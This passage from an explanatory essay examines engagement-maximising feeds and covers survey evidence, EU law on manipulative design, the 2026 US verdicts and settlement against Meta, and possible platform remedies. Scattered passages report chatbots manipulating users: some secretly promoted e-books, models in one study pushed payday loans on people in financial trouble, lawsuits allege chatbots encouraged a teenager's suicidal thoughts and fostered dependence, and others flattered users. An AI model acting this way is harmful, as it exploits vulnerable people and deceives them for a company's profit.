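But people can want to use a service and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American university students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, they wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The same students would pay $28 on average to have other students leave TikTok together with them, and $10 for Instagram, even though economists would normally take the first figures as what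 the services are worth to them.

Each of these students was right to stay while the others did, because leaving alone would have meant missing what everyone else was talking about. They weren't necessarily weak-willed or deceived. If the viewer watches for this reason, a time limit won't help her much. The study covered only students, who may depend on these apps more than older people do, and it is harder to put a value on a campus without TikTok than on one's own account.

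Newer work suggests that the average emotional harm is small. In experiments around the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid some people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with others who left for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. Effects this small are hard to reconcile with the idea that these services make most users miserable. However, the participants' friends stayed on the platforms, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of everyone leaving together.

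### The case for the platforms

No choice is free of influence. Parents, friends and shop windows all shape what people want, and even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. If influence made a choice inauthentic, no choice would be authentic. Susser and colleagues agree that people face countless influences, and object only to those that people can't recognise and allow for. This reply is reasonable, but it makes a large concession, because it implies that most recommendations are unobjectionable.

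Personalisation also saves users a lot of effort. Nobody can look through millions of videos, and a system that removes the worst of them helps people get what they want. Burr and colleagues regard this as the main benefit to the user, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, data can leave users better off even though the platform pursues only profit. The two lost hours should be weighed against the evenings when the viewer found something good in a minute and then went to bed.

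Users also learn. They turn off notifications, delete apps and complain to their friends. A company that annoys them enough will lose them, but this only loosely limits how far a platform can go. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users stay until almost all of the benefit has gone. The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok already understood their situation but kept using the app.

A more serious objection is that this argument is paternalistic. It assumes that the woman's plan to watch videos for twenty minutes reflects what she really wants better than the two hours she spent laughing at them. Her plan may have reflected what she thought a serious person ought to do with an evening. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that plans like hers show people's real preferences. A critic who assumes the same may do so because they prefer books to videos. Twitter users who said they didn't want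 the political posts its ranking chose for them may also have been describing the people they would like to be.

This objection is strong against outsiders who would decide for adults what is worth watching. It has much less force against the time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, which people chose to set for themselves. The objection also applies to well-meaning platforms. If the app secretly showed the viewer dull videos at ten o'clock to send her to bed, she might sleep better, but the company would still be making her decisions for her.

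### Which harms remain, and for whom?

Given these replies, the general charge that users' choices aren't really theirs fails. Changes in taste are also weak grounds for complaint by themselves, as long as nobody can say whose standard should count. But some people lose time by their own standards, as they show by limiting their use when they get the chance. Others stay only because everyone else does. And when a system acts on a weakness that its user can't discover, the user loses the chance to guard against it, even if the result is good.

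These losses don't fall evenly. The same feed might hold one person for five minutes and another all night, and a system that rewards watch time will learn most readily from the second. People who are short of money also have the least room for a bad decision. Temporary weaknesses matter too. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, mentions companies that estimate people's "prime vulnerability moments" and advertise beauty products to them then. Its other examples include marketing aimed at the elderly, and credit cards with delayed costs offered to the people most likely to be tempted.

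Susser and colleagues describe a Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

Much of the case for the platforms doesn't apply to children. Adults already make many decisions for them, so it isn't insulting to say that a ten-year-old should stop watching and go to sleep. Children have less practice at planning ahead, and they may lose more than an adult would by leaving an app that all their classmates use. It is also harder to tell what a feed has changed in them. The viewer can remember that she used to enjoy reading, but a child who has had a feed since the age of six may have no earlier tastes to compare with.

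## Which laws, lawsuits and design changes alter the incentive?

A platform earns advertising revenue when its app keeps someone watching past bedtime, even though the viewer loses sleep. Lawmakers can ban the techniques that keep people watching, limit the data those techniques use, change the default settings, or make the company pay for the harm. Platforms can also change what they optimise, but that often costs them money.

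### What the AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
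- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An ordinary feed ranked by watch time may not meet these conditions. Autoplay is neither subliminal nor deceptive, since viewers can see the next video start. Whether it is purposefully manipulative is less clear, because the Act doesn't define the phrase. The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended any harm, which matters if a network has learned by itself to exploit tired viewers. But the company could still argue that the technique wasn't used "purposefully" because nobody chose it.

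The test of material distortion is also hard to meet. A feed can easily lead someone to watch for another hour, but the test requires that it also impaired their ability to make an informed decision. If they knew what was on offer and could close the app, a court might conclude that the app had only tempted them. The case would be stronger against a system that saved its most gripping videos for the hour when a particular user rarely stops watching.

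Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the preamble allows for harm that builds up over time. One lost evening probably wouldn't count, but a year of poor sleep might. Someone would have to show that the feed caused it. Evidence of average effects would not help much, since leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state only slightly, so a regulator would need evidence about the worst-affected users.

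Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban does not require a hidden or deceptive technique, but the tests of material distortion and significant harm still apply. It could cover a chatbot that pushes payday loans on people in financial trouble, as the models in Maier and colleagues' study did. However, the list does not include tiredness or impulsiveness, the weaknesses a feed is most likely to detect.

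*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* criticised an earlier draft for covering only subliminal techniques, which have little proven effect. It also asked lawmakers to recognise harm to people's time and autonomy. The final law added manipulative and deceptive techniques, but it doesn't list lost time or autonomy as separate harms. The chatbots that secretly promoted e-books might therefore count as manipulative or deceptive and still be legal, because the law requires significant harm and a disappointing $7 novel causes little.

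### Deceptive interfaces and endless feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is easier to apply to feeds. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and does not require proof of significant harm. But it applies only to these platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

The European Commission has relied on other parts of the DSA in its case against TikTok. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take effective measures against them. The Commission therefore has to prove only that TikTok failed to examine the risk properly or did too little about it, not that the feed harmed a particular teenager.

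According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July it addressed the protection of minors.

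The findings of 6 November concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to users who have watched a few. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but the Commission found that the company had not analysed them properly. EU officials said this was the first time they had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and one told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

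*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that users already have direct control. It can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

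Dropping viewing time would change the objective, which few other legal measures do. But it might not end rabbit holes, because a teenager drawn to sad videos may watch, like and share them. The result would depend on what TikTok counted as an explicit preference. An answer to "Do you want more videos like this?" is closer to what the Commission seems to have in mind than a like, which is still a form of engagement.

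TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover could reach about $11 billion. Even that might not be enough to change the incentive, because if ranking by viewing time raised revenue by 5% a year, the extra revenue over three years would exceed a single 6% fine. The DSA also allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with a decision, which would remove the profit from continuing the practice.

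Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for clear, binding design rules instead of small fixes to one app. Such rules would apply to every platform at once, without years of investigation into each. But a rule that names infinite scroll may not cover whatever replaces it, whereas a duty to reduce risk can cover new features.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

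On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The Act would not apply until a year after it enters into force.

Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also create a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend without a new law. The Commission could itself investigate some infringements that affect much of the EU and fine the companies up to 6% of turnover.

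The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. Unlike the AI Act's list of harms, this estimate explicitly includes the value of lost time.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much to users (Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). An off switch helps people who know they have a problem and look for the switch. Other parts rely on disclosure. For example, influencers would have to mark each paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", although "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the e-book buyers.

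### Limits on data

Lawmakers can weaken a behaviour model by restricting the user data it relies on. The DSA bans online platforms from targeting ads by profiling minors, or by using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to profile anyone. The Digital Fairness Act would apply similar rules to other businesses. It would also ban them from using profiling to set personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people in ways likely to harm those groups.

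The ban on using sensitive data to target ads would apply to all customers. The rules for minors and vulnerable people would apply only if the business knew "with reasonable certainty" that someone was a minor or, in the case of prices, vulnerable. The business would not have to collect more data to find out, which protects privacy but also gives businesses a reason not to check. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not include it.

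Neither law stops a platform from using an adult's viewing history to rank a feed. Limits on stored profiles may also have little effect on advertising in chatbots, since a chatbot can select an ad using what the user has just typed. For example, a person who asks how to pay an overdue bill reveals a financial problem even if the chatbot has no stored profile of them.

Restricting data makes ads less relevant and so less valuable to the firm. The loss could be large, given how much Meta's models improve with longer user histories. Users might not gain as much, because they might see fewer ads that exploit their weaknesses but also fewer for products they would be glad to find.

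### Feeds without profiling

Under Article 38 of the DSA, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. A platform can therefore comply while most users stay on the personalised feed, because they prefer it or because they never open the settings.

Australia's government announced a similar plan, called "my feed, my way", in September 2026. Platforms would have to let people opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see mainly posts from friends, family and pages they follow. They would also be responsible for protecting under-18s from content such as pornography and online bullying, and would face fines if they failed.

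Perhaps few people will use the option to switch off personalised recommendations. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would do so if they could. The real share could be lower, since saying yes in a survey takes less effort than changing a setting. If the other four in five prefer personalised feeds, it is right that they keep them. But the people who would benefit most from switching, such as those who scroll late at night against their own wishes, may be the least likely to do it.

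People who do switch to a chronological feed may see more content from untrustworthy sources, as Facebook users did in Guess and colleagues' experiment. The chronological feed also reduced the time people spent on the service, which is the main drawback for the platform. Turning off X's algorithm didn't reverse its effects on opinion, so an opt-out may work better for new users than for people who have used the ranked feed for years.

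### The American trials

In the United States, most of the pressure in 2026 came from lawsuits. In March, a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that both companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

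Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the woman's lawyers got around this protection by focusing on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which the companies had created themselves. The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, arguing publicly that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

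One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's case over harm to children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In August the judge ordered the company to pay $567 million to address the harm, mostly through treatment services for young people (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

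The largest sum came from a settlement on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland. The states accused Meta of designing features that led children to use Instagram and Facebook compulsively, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. The judge approved the deal that day for the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

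Meta made a net profit of about $60.5 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would earn back each sum as follows:

| Case | Sum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with YouTube | $6 million | 52 minutes |
| New Mexico jury's penalty | $375 million | 2.3 days |
| New Mexico judge's order | $567 million | 3.4 days |
| Settlement with the states, minimum | $12.2 billion | 74 days |
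| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 103 days |

If Meta paid the maximum in ten equal parts, each would be $1.7 billion, or 2.8% of a year's profit. Better ad models would cover that payment if they raised Meta's revenue by around 0.7%. A fixed sum for past conduct also doesn't reduce the profit Meta makes from each additional hour of a teenager's attention.

Future lawsuits might change the incentive. Thousands of similar cases are pending, and if 3,000 of them each ended in a $6 million award, the companies would owe $18 billion. But each plaintiff has to prove their own harm, and many cases will settle. In the next Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, all four companies had settled by 2 November on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). One critic of Snap believed the company had feared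 what its internal documents would reveal. Settlements compensate plaintiffs sooner, but they can keep such documents from the public.

### Two hours a day

The conditions of the states' settlement may change Meta's behaviour more than the money does. Users under 18 will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The apps will interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must also hide like counts, block notifications during school hours and offer teenagers a feed without personalisation.

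Parents can lift both Meta's daily limit and its night-time block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) nevertheless describes the daily limit as a hard cap lasting five years. Because parents can lift them, both restrictions are strong defaults, unlike Australia's opt-out, which does nothing until a user acts.

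A two-hour limit removes the profit from keeping a teenager for a third hour, but the company still profits from the first two, so its feed can still favour whatever holds a teenager's attention until the limit. The limit may also send some teenagers to other platforms, as the chronological feed sent some Instagram users to TikTok in 2020.

The settlement partly allows for this. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour on each platform and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., both for ten years. Meta's payment can also rise towards the maximum, but Meta would no longer be the only company turning teenagers away. Common limits might also help teenagers who stay on an app only because their friends are there, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together.

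There is some evidence that time limits work. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, adults who could set their own limits reduced their use by 16%. But teenagers may look for ways around limits that somebody else has set, for example by lying about their age, so much will depend on how well Meta checks ages.

### Free speech and chatbots

The main objection to the American verdicts is that design and content can't really be separated. Nobody would get addicted to scrolling endlessly through dull videos, so a jury that blames the scroll may in effect be punishing a platform for what it showed. A smaller company might respond to such verdicts by removing lawful posts about depression, including ones that help people. The defendants in Los Angeles repeatedly objected that the case was straying into content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*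 (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns supporters of the verdicts to consider what they are cheering for.

American courts have not fully settled whether recommendation feeds are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as protected expression, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. A feed that maximises watch time expresses little more than a prediction of what users will watch, so it may have a weaker claim to protection. Time limits and quiet hours are easier to defend in court than rules about which posts may appear, because they apply regardless of what the posts say.

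Chatbot companies may find it harder to avoid liability by attributing content to other people, since their products write the answers. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that its design fostered dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Such suits could make chatbots that flatter users expensive for companies, even when users rate the flattering answers highly.

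### Changes that platforms could make themselves

A platform can rank by what people say they want as well as by what they do. This may reduce engagement very little. YouTube already uses star ratings, and the short-video service that trained its recommender partly on questionnaires gained watch time as well as satisfaction. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that such a ranking would make Twitter feeds less angry but more one-sided. Penalising a recommender for changes in users' preferences goes further, but it reduced engagement by about 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. None of these tests shows that users were better off a year later.

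Users could also choose the goal of their feed. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people pick feeds built by other users or organisations. On a video app, someone might choose "help me learn Spanish" or "stop at ten o'clock". The platform would lose some viewing time and some control over what appears beside its ads, and it would have to explain the choices clearly. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X mostly assigned people to a feed, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people choose one. Few people may use the option, as with earlier ones, and some will choose feeds that keep them up late.

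Charging users instead of advertisers removes one reason to predict purchases. Meta earned about $17.50 in ad revenue from each of its roughly 3.6 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, or just under $6 a month. In rich countries, a subscription at that price would probably bring in less than ads do, because advertisers there pay far more than average to reach people. The people most willing to subscribe are also likely to be among those advertisers value most, and people who can't afford a subscription would keep the ads.

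Subscriptions also don't remove the incentive to hold people's attention. A company that needs customers to renew still wants them to use its product, and companion apps that sell subscriptions have used guilt to stop people leaving. But under a flat fee, extra hours of use earn the company nothing more unless they make renewal more likely. A platform could give a random group of users free subscriptions to test whether it steers subscribers less than other users.

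Outside audits can support all of these changes. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and researchers provide another check where they can get data. An auditor could inspect the reward and the weights behind a feed, which outsiders normally can't see. A large platform can easily afford the fee, but it has more to lose if the auditor finds something that helps a regulator or a plaintiff. But an audit that only confirms that a company followed its own procedures provides little evidence of what happened to its users.

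Meta's settlement requires more than that. An independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work. They could learn most if Meta introduced the limits in some randomly chosen states a few months before the others. The auditor could then compare teenagers' sleep, mood and time on other apps in the two groups of states, and find out whether a two-hour limit helps teenagers or mostly leads them to switch to TikTok.
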